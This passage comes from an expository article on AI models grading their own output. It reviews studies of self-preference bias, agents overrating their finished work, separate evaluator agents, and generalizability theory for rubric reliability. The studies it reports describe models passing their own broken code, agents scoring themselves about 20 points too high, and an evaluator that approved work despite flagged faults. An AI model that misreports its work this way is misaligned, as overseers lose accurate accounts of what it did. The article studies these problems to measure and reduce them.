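The third test set was HealthBench, the medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. No program can check these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five large models as correct. Six judges had ratios reliably above 1, four had ratios reliably below 1, and two showed no clear difference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54. Compared with how they rated models in general, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 in overall scores, and Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9.

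The Llama models, by contrast, graded their own answers more strictly than those of unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed its own answers on 17 percent of the criteria they failed, and unrelated models' answers on 24 percent, for a ratio of 0.71. Llama 4 Scout's ratio was 0.80. Both models wrote weak answers, whose faults might have been easier to see, but their ratios hardly changed when the comparison included only models of similar quality. Both models had ratios above 1 on LiveCodeBench, so a model's self-preference can vary between benchmarks, and one can't measure it once and subtract it from the model's scores.

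The majority verdict came from a panel of models that included at least one from each judge's family. Excluding the judge's own family from the panel raised GPT-5's ratio to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26, while Maverick's stayed at 0.70. Self-preference was also stronger on conversations that tested communication or emergency referrals, and slightly stronger on criteria that describe a fault. The estimated effect for communication is very uncertain, ranging from almost none to very large.

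### When another model is wrong about the same question

A model's own failures come from the questions that defeated it, and a model that couldn't answer a question may not recognise the right answer either. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a comparison that holds this difficulty constant. They gave a judge its own wrong answer alongside another model's better answer and recorded the probability that it preferred its own. Then they swapped the judge's answer for a third model's wrong answer to the same question and recorded the probability again. They counted only the difference as self-preference:

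difference = P(judge prefers its own wrong answer) − P(judge prefers the third model's wrong answer).

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice examination questions, Qwen2.5-7B preferred its own wrong answer 53 percent of the time. It preferred other models' wrong answers only 10 percentage points less often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons on nine datasets, only 10.4 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported remained after accounting for how often models preferred other models' wrong answers.

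This finding doesn't make self-scores any safer, because a model that can't tell its answer is wrong may still approve it. It does affect which model should do the grading instead. If the main problem is that models favour their own answers, any other model will grade better. But if a model mostly approves wrong answers because it can't recognise the errors, switching to another model helps only if that model can detect them.

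Most of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested were also small or old by current standards, and the difference tended to grow with model size. Among the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, it rose with each increase in size, from 3 points at 3 billion parameters to 19 points at 72 billion. GPT-5, a much stronger model, had the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench, which fits this pattern. The judges also had to choose between two answers, and Pombal and colleagues found considerably more self-preference in that format than when judges marked each criterion separately.

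### Self-preference without a text to recognise

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. Each model did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Every model chose from the same prewritten sentences and wrote none of its own, so a judge could not recognise its own style.

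Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own more than a point higher, but nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the severity of each judge and the quality of each model's selections, and left out two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. The remaining self-preference averaged 0.003 points, but judges varied widely, with some favouring their own selections and others scoring them lower. The adjustment for quality also relies on the judges' own scores, so any preference shared by all ten models would count as quality.

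The researchers then labelled each selection as the judge's own or another language model's, and half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually made them. All ten judges showed this effect.

Results differed for judges of ordinary text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each judge gave its own answer to medical questions with the rank outside judges gave that answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even after an adjustment for generosity. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced it, whereas we would expect an increase based on Chae and colleagues' work.

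### Work in the model's own turn

In the studies so far, the judge received the work in a new prompt. But a model that follows a self-applied rubric usually writes its answer and then scores it in the same response. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters.

In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, taken from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software. Each project's tests determined whether a patch worked. GPT-5 also rated the correctness of its patches on a ten-point scale under three conditions. In the first, it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In the second, the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the user presented the patch in a new conversation as a proposed solution.

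Khullar and colleagues use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to report how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every working patch outranks every broken one, and random ratings would give 0.5.

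| Where the patch appeared | AUROC of GPT-5's ratings |
|---|---|
| Same response as the rating | 0.89 |
| GPT-5's previous turn | 0.92 |
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 |

GPT-5 put about 1 in 100 pairs of working and broken patches in the wrong order when it rated them in a fresh conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it rated each patch in the response that contained it. General leniency could not cause this increase in errors, because adding two points to every rating would leave the order of the patches unchanged. The ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working patches, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

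Placement mattered only when the model had actually written the patch. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own earlier work. A developer who tests a self-grader on stored answers from other models could therefore miss the problem.

Telling the judge outright who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues tested this on another set of patches, which contained security flaws. In a fresh conversation, they told the judge that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings mostly stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Chae and colleagues did find that labels moved scores, but by a similar amount, only 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Position in the conversation raised the broken patches' ratings more than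 any label did.

GPT-5 ranked patches almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, yet it passed 38 percent of its own failures on LiveCodeBench, where it also saw its code in a new prompt. The results may differ because the first task required rating a whole patch and the second required a prediction about a single hidden test. AUROC also measures only the order of the ratings, so a judge could score 0.99 while rating most broken patches as acceptable. A fresh conversation improves self-grading, but a model may still pass its failing answers.

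### Agents that score a long piece of work

Self-scores are most tempting for long tasks, where checking the work takes a person hours. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studied whether agents can manage their own working time, but it also had agents score their own results. The task came from ProgramBench, where an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests measure how much of the new program works.

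In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to end their work by printing a score for it from 0 to 100, "estimated from your own sense of effort". Both overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. They often predicted scores near 80 even when the true score was much lower. Their predictions correlated little with their true scores on individual programs, so they are little help in deciding which programs need more work.

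In a later experiment, newer models were asked "How well did you do?" in a separate turn after they finished the work. GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated itself, giving scores in the mid-90s to several programs that passed fewer than half of their tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave 86 to two programs whose actual scores were 99.5 and 96.7. But both models overrated their attempts to rebuild PHP, a large programming language, each guessing about 70 for programs that scored 7 and 14.5.

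Opus 5 may be more modest than the other models, or its self-scores may just vary too little. A model that gives itself about 85 on most tasks will look modest if it usually succeeds and overconfident if it often fails, and Opus 5 passed 96.8 percent of the tests on average. Since the two experiments used different models, they don't show whether moving the question to a separate turn helped. Because no other model scored the same programs, the 20 points could come from general leniency, self-preference, blindness, or any mixture of them. The agents also had no rubric, and the instruction in the earlier experiment could easily be read as asking how hard they had tried.

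### Possible explanations

One proposed explanation for self-preference is that models favour text they find familiar. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word, as it can with its own text. Pombal and colleagues tested this explanation on the nine models with public weights. They used only the quarter of all answers that each judge found most predictable, so that the judge's own answers and the others were about equally familiar. The combined self-preference ratio was close to 1 on two test sets but still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation for code. It may explain more elsewhere. The story selections are consistent with that, because self-preference disappeared there once the judges had no text of their own to read.

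A judge may also be lenient because it recognises its own work. When Pombal and colleagues had the nine models guess whether they had written each answer, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for answers that a judge correctly claimed as its own and 0.72 for those it failed to claim. The association is strong, but it doesn't show that recognition causes the leniency. A judge might claim an answer because it looks good, and pass it for the same reason.

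Khullar and colleagues favour prior commitment as the explanation, by analogy with people who defend a decision because they made it. On this account, a model that has written a patch continues in a way that is consistent with having written a good one. This explains the difference between a model's own turn and a fresh conversation, and why that difference vanished when another model had written the patch. It can't explain self-preference on LiveCodeBench, where the judge had no earlier turn to be consistent with.

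Shared blind spots explain failures that persist in a fresh conversation and in other models. The best evidence for them comes from Roytburg and colleagues, who found that judges were nearly as likely to be fooled by another model's wrong answer as by their own. Judges may also favour models that behave like them, according to earlier work cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judge panels. But shared blind spots can't explain every case. Khullar and colleagues cite *Self-Correction Bench*, a 2025 study by Tsui and others, in which models corrected errors that came from outside but not identical errors in their own output, so they didn't fail for lack of knowledge.

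These explanations are compatible, and each may account for a different part of the problem. None of them suggests that models have special insight into their own work that could compensate. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 predicted that a misleading addition to an arithmetic problem would not change its answer, but it changed in nine out of ten attempts. Training improved such predictions, but apparently without giving the models privileged access to how they reach their answers. Developers can also train models to score themselves accurately.

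### Panels, more reasoning and separate evaluators

A panel of judges reduces self-preference because one member's bias toward its own answers seldom decides the vote. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five models from different families and recalculated the ratio for each member's answers. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.2 to 4.2, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, where self-preference was already weaker, chance could explain the change in every member's ratio.

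Panels can't remove errors that their members share. The five judges agreed with one another more than chance would predict on LiveCodeBench tests that every model's code had failed. The correct mark on these tests was always a fail, so the judges must have tended to pass the same broken programs. Pombal and colleagues conclude that a panel mainly needs accurate judges, but the regression they offer as support suggests the opposite. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, which is higher when the members are more accurate. The drop in GPT-5's ratio is better evidence that panels help.

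More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced judges' self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, especially for Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two judges on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 84 percent of criteria correctly at its default setting and 92 percent at every higher setting, while its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7. These ratios are imprecise, and a rising ratio need not mean that self-scores got worse. The ratio also rises if reasoning removes more errors from a judge's marks for other models' work than from its marks for its own, even though both sets of marks have improved.

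A separate evaluator can gather new evidence, which a model can't do just by reasoning longer about what it already has. Anthropic described such an evaluator in a 2026 engineering report on building whole applications with Claude. One agent wrote the software, and another opened it in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and graded it against criteria. According to the report, agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, and this was worst in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

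The separation did not remove the leniency. In early runs, the evaluator identified real faults, then concluded that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The author read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading was reasonable.

In one comparison, a single agent built a video game maker whose game did not respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, but the run cost more than twenty times as much. The full system had a planning agent as well as an evaluator, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, and the report gives no error rates for either arrangement. With a newer Claude model, the evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the model could already do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. Even after tuning,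 the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in parts of the application it had not explored thoroughly.

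## Where the variance in self-given scores comes from

A model may give a review 10 points the first time it scores it and 8 the second, and a small change in the template's wording may lower the score to 7. When scores vary this much for the same review, a single self-score is a poor measure of any quality of the review.

Generalizability theory, or G-theory, is a statistical method for finding how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in their 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) gives a fuller modern account. Cronbach's group had tests of people in mind, but the method works just as well for a model that scores text.

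### Facets and variance components

In classical test theory, every score is a true score plus a single random error. G-theory, which grew out of it, divides that error by source. The investigator first decides what the scores should distinguish, which is called the object of measurement. This is usually people in an examination, but here it is the model's reviews, which we write as p.

Next the investigator lists the facets. A facet is a set of similar measurement conditions that the investigator would accept as interchangeable. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) uses the example of a writing test with two facets, essay prompts and raters. A self-applied rubric also has at least two facets, the wording of the grading instructions (q) and the run (r), since a model can give different marks each time it grades. The investigator decides which conditions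 are interchangeable, but Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, points out that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument, so it doesn't count as another wording.

Suppose a developer has a model grade 50 of its reviews under three wordings, twice under each. Every score is then a sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + review effect + wording effect + review-by-wording effect + residual.

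The review effect is how far a review's average lies above or below the overall mean. The wording effect is a difference in severity, as when one wording lowers every review's score by a point. The review-by-wording effect changes the order of the reviews, as when one wording favours long reviews and another favours short ones. The residual holds the variation from run to run and anything else the design leaves out. Because these effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

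σ²(score) = σ²(p) + σ²(q) + σ²(pq) + σ²(res).

These four terms are the variance components, and a generalizability study, or G study, estimates them. The usual tool is analysis of variance, which produces a mean square for each source. A mean square contains the source's own variance and some of the variance from other sources. In this design the expected values are

MS(res) = σ²(res)

MS(pq) = σ²(res) + 2σ²(pq)

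MS(p) = σ²(res) + 2σ²(pq) + 6σ²(p)

MS(q) = σ²(res) + 2σ²(pq) + 100σ²(q).

The multipliers are the numbers of scores, which are 2 for each review under each wording, 6 for each review and 100 for each wording. If the mean squares are 0.5, 1.1, 8.3 and 31.1, the residual is 0.5, σ²(pq) is (1.1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.3, σ²(p) is (8.3 − 1.1)/6 = 1.2, and σ²(q) is (31.1 − 1.1)/100 = 0.3.

### Predicting the reliability of other designs

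A decision study, or D study, uses these components to predict how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of wordings and runs. The answer depends on what the scores are for. If the model wants to pick the best of several drafts, only their order matters. A severe wording does no harm, because it lowers every draft equally. The error for such relative decisions is

σ²(δ) = σ²(pq)/n_q + σ²(res)/(n_q n_r),

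where n_q is the number of wordings and n_r is the number of runs under each. If the model instead compares its score with a pass mark, a severe wording can turn a pass into a fail, so the error for absolute decisions includes the wording effect as well:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(q)/n_q.

Each kind of error has its own coefficient. Both coefficients run from 0 to 1:

generalizability coefficient (relative) = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(δ)]

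dependability coefficient (absolute) = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(Δ)].

With one wording and one run, the relative error is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the generalizability coefficient is 1.2/2.0 = 0.60. With three wordings and two runs under each, the relative error falls to 0.3/3 + 0.5/6 = 0.18, and the coefficient rises to 0.87.

| Design | Gradings per review | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
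|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 run | 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1 wording, 6 runs | 6 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 3 wordings, 2 runs each | 6 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 6 wordings, 1 run each | 6 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Six runs of one wording help much less than six wordings with one run each, although both take six gradings. Repetition averages out only the residual, so even unlimited runs of a single wording would leave the relative coefficient at 1.2/1.5 = 0.80. The square root of the absolute error is about 1.05 points for a single grading, so a review that deserves an 8 could easily get a 7 or a 9.

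In G-theory, a developer who will only ever use one wording can treat it as fixed. The review-by-wording variance then counts as part of the signal, and the relative coefficient for a single run rises from 0.60 to (1.2 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.75. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives a similar example, in which fixing the essay prompts of a writing test raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. The scores haven't changed, but the developer can now say only that the model would grade these reviews much the same way again under this wording, not how it would grade them under another.

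### When the template counts as signal

The coefficient of 0.87 is high, but σ²(p) includes every lasting difference between reviews that affects their scores. A review's average might be high because its judgment is sound or because it completes the template. Suppose these two influences are independent, with judgment contributing 0.3 of the 1.2 and template completion contributing 0.9.

| Share of the variance in scores from | 1 wording, 1 run | 3 wordings, 2 runs each | Unlimited wordings and runs |
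|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Template | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0 |

These are shares of the variance that affects the order of reviews. Grading each review six times instead of once cuts the error share by two-thirds, but most of the difference is added to the template share. The judgment share rises only from 0.15 to 0.22 and cannot exceed 0.25 however many gradings are added. A review's score would correlate 0.39 with the quality of its judgment after one grading, 0.47 after six, and at most 0.50.

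The figures would look better if good judgment and complete templates tended to occur together, because a score that followed the template would then partly follow judgment too. The score would still be wrong for the polished review that approves the faulty code. The developer also can't calculate from the scores how much of the variance comes from judgment and how much from the template, because σ²(p) is 1.2 regardless of the split.

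In a tutorial, Kishore built a flaw of this kind into artificial data to see which checks would find it. He simulated three models rating 120 written requests in which language learners asked a professor for more time on an assignment. Each model rated the requests from 0 to 5 for appropriateness, using four wordings of one rubric and five runs with each wording. Unlike the simulated human raters, the simulated models gave extra credit for length.

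Agreement between runs of the same model and wording had a median of 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement. The generalizability coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74 when differences between models and wordings counted as error. Five runs of one combination raised it to 0.78, whereas four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Averaged over all the models and wordings, the scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human rating. None of these checks revealed the bonus for length, which appeared only when Kishore tested whether the gap between model and human scores grew with the length of the request. The gap grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length.

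Because the data are simulated, these figures are not evidence of how real models rate requests. They show that scores can have a high coefficient and agree closely with human ratings even when every grader shares a bias. In self-grading, that bias could be toward completed templates instead of length.

### One grader under one wording

Most self-applied rubrics produce far less data than Kishore's design, because one model grades each response once under one set of instructions. Researchers can still calculate a reliability coefficient from the marks on the separate criteria without further grading. When each criterion is marked met or unmet, they usually use KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which is high when responses that meet one criterion tend to meet the others too.

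Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that this coefficient doesn't measure the grader. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain. Zhu chose which claims went into each answer, so the correct marks were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers, and 180 of its responses were usable. It misjudged 4.7 percent of the claims, and nearly all of these errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4 percent of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present.

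KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks, so a perfect grader would have looked no more reliable. The values were this close partly by chance, because Haiku's mistakes happened to cluster in a way that raised the coefficient. But simulations confirmed that the choice of answers affected KR-20 more than the grader did. With the error rate held at 4.7 percent, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by making the answers more varied in quality.

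G-theory coefficients also depend on how much the responses vary. If the 50 reviews in our example had been closer in quality, with σ²(p) at 0.2 and the same errors, the coefficient for a single grading would have been 0.20 instead of 0.60. A low coefficient may therefore mean only that the reviews were about equally good.

For a self-applied template, the more likely danger is a misleadingly high KR-20. If the model either follows the whole template or ignores it, the marks for the five steps will rise and fall together, and KR-20 will be high even if none of the marks reflects judgment.

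Measuring how much the grader itself contributes to the variance requires either correct marks for comparison or varied grading conditions. For graders without correct marks, Zhu proposes paraphrasing the instructions while keeping the responses and criteria the same. Running the same instructions again is not enough. In an early test, the judge gave 20 answers identical scores both times, for a coefficient of 1.00, but a bad judge that repeated its scores would have got the same coefficient. In simulation, the paraphrasing design detected the effect of wording even when the judge never varied under a given wording. But estimates from three wordings were very imprecise, with dependability coefficients mostly between 0.67 and 0.99 across studies of the same simulated judge. Zhu also shows that a related index, for dependability at a pass mark, is not the probability of a correct decision.

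### When the author is the only grader

Self-grading adds a problem that more wordings and runs can't solve, because each response has only one grader and that grader is its author. We can write the average score that grader j gives to author a as

X(j, a) = μ + g(j) + b(a) + s(j, a),

where μ is the overall mean, g(j) is the grader's leniency, b(a) is the quality of the author's work, and s(j, a) is any special favour this grader shows this author. When models grade only themselves, j and a are always the same, and every score is

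X(a, a) = μ + g(a) + b(a) + s(a, a).

A self-given score is the sum of the quality of the work, the model's leniency as a grader and its favour towards its own work, so a high score could come from any of them. Repeating the grading gives a more precise estimate of the sum but doesn't separate its parts.

Separating them requires a crossed design, in which every model grades every model's work. In this invented example, three models review the same software changes, and each then grades all the reviews.

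| Grader | Average score for A's reviews | For B's reviews | For C's reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Model B | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Model C | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Self-grading alone would give us only the diagonal, where all three models get an 8. The rest of the table shows that they got the same score for different reasons. A writes the best reviews, and both other graders rank them first among reviews that aren't their own. B grades more leniently than A, giving every model's reviews one point more. C writes the weakest reviews and grades strictly, except when grading its own. A scores C's reviews one point below B's. If C did the same, it would give itself a 5, so its 8 includes 3 points of favouritism.

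*K-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on real scientific requests, uses a formula for this that works on any such table. It takes the gap between a judge's score for itself and its average score for others, then subtracts the same gap in the other judges' scores, leaving out their scores for themselves. For C this gives (8 − 6.5) − (6.5 − 8) = 3, and for A and B it gives 0. The calculation needs at least three models, because with two, the comparison would have to include the other model's self-score. On K-Bench's panel, the strictest judge was markedly less strict with itself, much like C.

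*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that can read images, first had models grade their own conversations, then had all eleven models grade every conversation. After subtracting each grader's leniency and each author's average, it found that every model scored its own conversations too high, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model had the largest excess, at 12.9 points. These estimates are slightly too small because the study's averages include the self-scores. The same method would find only 1.3 of C's 3 points, but the underestimate shrinks as the number of models grows.

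Without a correction for answer quality, models that write well can look like biased graders. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a judge may score itself above others simply because the others write worse, which can be mistaken for self-bias. *Who Judges Matters* measured how large this mistake can be when judges favour models from their own family. When the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for others, Qwen appeared to have a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi none. But Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. When they instead compared different judges' support for the same family, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points.

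A crossed design doesn't always find a self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) looked for one in tables of this kind and detected none, and it cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own work and nine marked it down. Any preference that all the judges share, such as one for finished templates, also counts as quality, as with the story selections. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead subtracts a trusted "gold" judge's score from the model's own, which works only if the gold judge doesn't share the bias. For code, hidden tests like those used for the self-preference ratio avoid the problem.

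A developer who uses only one model has the same difficulty in a different form. The model's general leniency raises all its scores, and therefore the overall mean, by the same amount. Neither coefficient counts this leniency as error, because the design has no other grader for comparison. A model that adds 2 points to everything it writes could have a dependability coefficient of 0.95 and still pass most of its bad reviews.

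The crossed design also can't reproduce self-grading exactly. A model often grades its own review in the response that contains it, but other models have to read that review in a new prompt. GPT-5 was worse at telling its working patches from its broken ones when it graded them in the same response. For a fair comparison, the model that wrote the review should also grade it in a new prompt. Adding its scores from the original response then makes placement (same response or new prompt) another facet.

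### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough study of model graders along these lines. Twelve models from four providers scored student essays, so the study measures severity and consistency but not self-preference. Of the 2,377 essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, the ENEM, which marks essays on five competencies for a total of up to 1,000 points. The other 1,400 were English essays from the ASAP collection, each scored by two trained human raters. Each model scored every essay at least three times, except for one that its provider withdrew before the English essays were scored. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

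The judges differed widely in severity. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. On the English essays, the gap between the most and least severe judges was 15 to 33 percent of the scoring range, while the two human raters differed by about 1 percent. The gap between the extremes of eleven judges tends to be larger than the gap between two raters, but even by standard deviation, a fairer comparison, the models' spread was 8 to 15 times the humans'.

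Anyone choosing a judge by its correlation with human scores would have missed this, because the correlation stays the same when a judge takes 189 points off every essay. All twelve correlations on the Brazilian essays were between 0.47 and 0.56.

The G study of the Brazilian essays shows where the rest of the variance came from.

| Source | Share of variance (%) | Does repeating the same judge reduce it? |
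|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7 | No, this is the signal |
| Judge (severity) | 16.7 | No |
| Judge × essay (different order of essays) | 14.3 | No |
| Run-to-run variation | 7.8 | Yes |
| Essay prompt | 3.5 | No |
| Judge × prompt | 1.0 | No |

Differences in severity between judges accounted for only 0.2 percent of the variance in Lin's study, where the judges mostly had official answers to compare with. An essay has no official answer, so each judge has to apply its own standard of quality.

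We can also use the variance components to compare scoring designs for essays on the same prompt. One run by one judge has a relative coefficient of 0.72 and an absolute coefficient of 0.59. Three runs by the same judge raise these only to 0.77 and 0.62, while one run by each of three judges raises them to 0.88 and 0.81. A self-applied rubric that has the model score itself three times and average the results uses the single-judge design, which costs less but is less reliable.

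Sunkavalli also measured how consistent each judge was with itself. Nine judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Much of their inconsistency came from the temperature setting, which controls the randomness of a model's output. But consistency did not bring human-level accuracy. On the four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli compared each judge's typical error with the typical difference between the two human raters. The best judge did slightly better than the humans on one set (2.63 points against 2.74) and worse on the other three, including one where its error was 3.54 points against the humans' 1.88. Averaging more runs makes a judge's score steadier but does not remove its bias.

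Adjusting a judge's scores by their average difference from human scores on 100 essays removed most of the judge's severity, but not its disagreements about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, one severe judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, initially failed many essays that the human scores would have passed, and these wrongful fails made up 56 percent of the whole set. After the correction, wrongful fails made up 10 percent and wrongful passes 16 percent, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

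The severity figures also apply only to the conditions that produced them. An independent paraphrase of the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity, but a paraphrase of the English rubrics did not. Replacing the five marks with a single overall mark changed some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation. The judges could also output only about 100 tokens, so they could not reason before scoring.

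### Null results on rankings, updates and halo

Several of Sunkavalli's predictions failed, including the prediction that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with humans. The correction reversed 16 pairs in the ranking, but all of the reversals could have been due to chance. The largest was 0.029 on the measure of agreement, below the threshold of 0.107. The test was too conservative to rule out smaller effects.

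Another prediction, that updates to a model would change its severity without affecting its agreement with humans, was only partly right. Severity changed by 19 to 133 points in all five comparisons of an older model with a newer one, but agreement also clearly changed in four of them. People who monitored only agreement could therefore have noticed a change in those four.

The results on halo are less settled. Halo is the tendency to let one overall impression influence every separate mark, so that an essay with elegant sentences also gets a high mark for its argument. In a self-applied rubric, a model that has rated its review highly overall may give itself 2 points on all five steps. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's marks on different competencies after accounting for the essay's overall quality. In the registered comparison, this correlation averaged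 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for the human raters, which suggested that models have more halo than people.

That comparison used Portuguese essays for the models and English ones for the humans. When Sunkavalli had the models mark the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the result reversed. On one set, the models' halo ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, and the two humans scored 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the models ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, and the humans scored 0.53 and 0.59. No model exceeded the human with more halo on either set. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result and regards the question as open. Marking each competency in a separate request roughly halved the models' median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, a reduction that a model doesn't get when it marks its whole template in one response.

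### Tasks as a facet

An earlier study, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), found the opposite pattern of severity. Thirty college students of Chinese each completed two story tasks and two email tasks from the AP Chinese exam. Two trained human raters and seven models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

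Here the models differed less in severity than the two humans did. On the story tasks, the variance component for severity was 0.036 for the models and 0.091 for the humans. But the models disagreed more about which students were better. The component for disagreement over a particular student on a particular task, which includes leftover error, was 0.311 for the models and 0.068 for the humans. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.71 for the models and 0.81 for the humans. These estimates are rough, since there were only 30 students and the human figures come from a single pair of raters. The models had also received example texts with scores, which may have brought their standards closer together.

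Song and colleagues also show how much the coefficient depends on treating the task as a facet. They calculated it twice for one rater and one task, first for that task alone and then for the whole range of similar tasks.

| Rater and task type | This task only | Any similar task |
|---|---|---|
| Human, story | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Human, email | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Model, story | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Model, email | 0.65 | 0.29 |

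The first column corresponds to the agreement between raters that most studies report. It is higher because a student who happens to do well on one email is counted as a good student, rather than a lucky one as in the second column.

The same choice arises with self-scores. If the developer only wants to know whether this review of the batch function is sound, the task is fixed, and only wordings, runs and graders matter. The code changes become a facet too when the question is whether the model reviews code well in general. Rescoring one review under different wordings can't answer that, because the model may do well with batches and badly with dates, so the developer needs scores on many different changes.

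## How grading standards drift

Collecting scores on many code changes takes time, and the grader's standard may change in the meantime. Examination researchers call this rater drift and have studied it in human graders for decades. Drift is harder to detect in a model that grades itself, because an update to the model changes the writer and the grader together.

### Drift in human examiners

An examiner's severity can drift, so that an essay that would get 7 points in the first week gets 6 in the third. An examiner can also become less consistent, giving marks that scatter more widely around the right ones without being higher or lower on average. Or the examiner may start to use the scale differently, for example by avoiding very high and very low marks.

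Studies disagree on whether markers become more severe or more lenient over time. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013), a report for England's examinations regulator, reviews several. In one, ten raters spent a week marking the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren, and nine became more severe and one more lenient. In another, 78 raters of an English test were slightly more severe after several weeks than at the start. But *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report on a national writing test, found that on the shorter task new markers had become half a mark more lenient by their fifth check, and experienced markers a quarter of a mark. Both groups had started out too severe, so becoming more lenient brought them closer to the expert marks. These markers also knew they could lose their jobs over poor marking.

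Individual raters can become harsher or more lenient even when average severity stays stable. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found no overall trend in severity on England's national curriculum tests, but individual raters' severity varied considerably over time. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods of a Californian examination and found that it drifted towards the mean.

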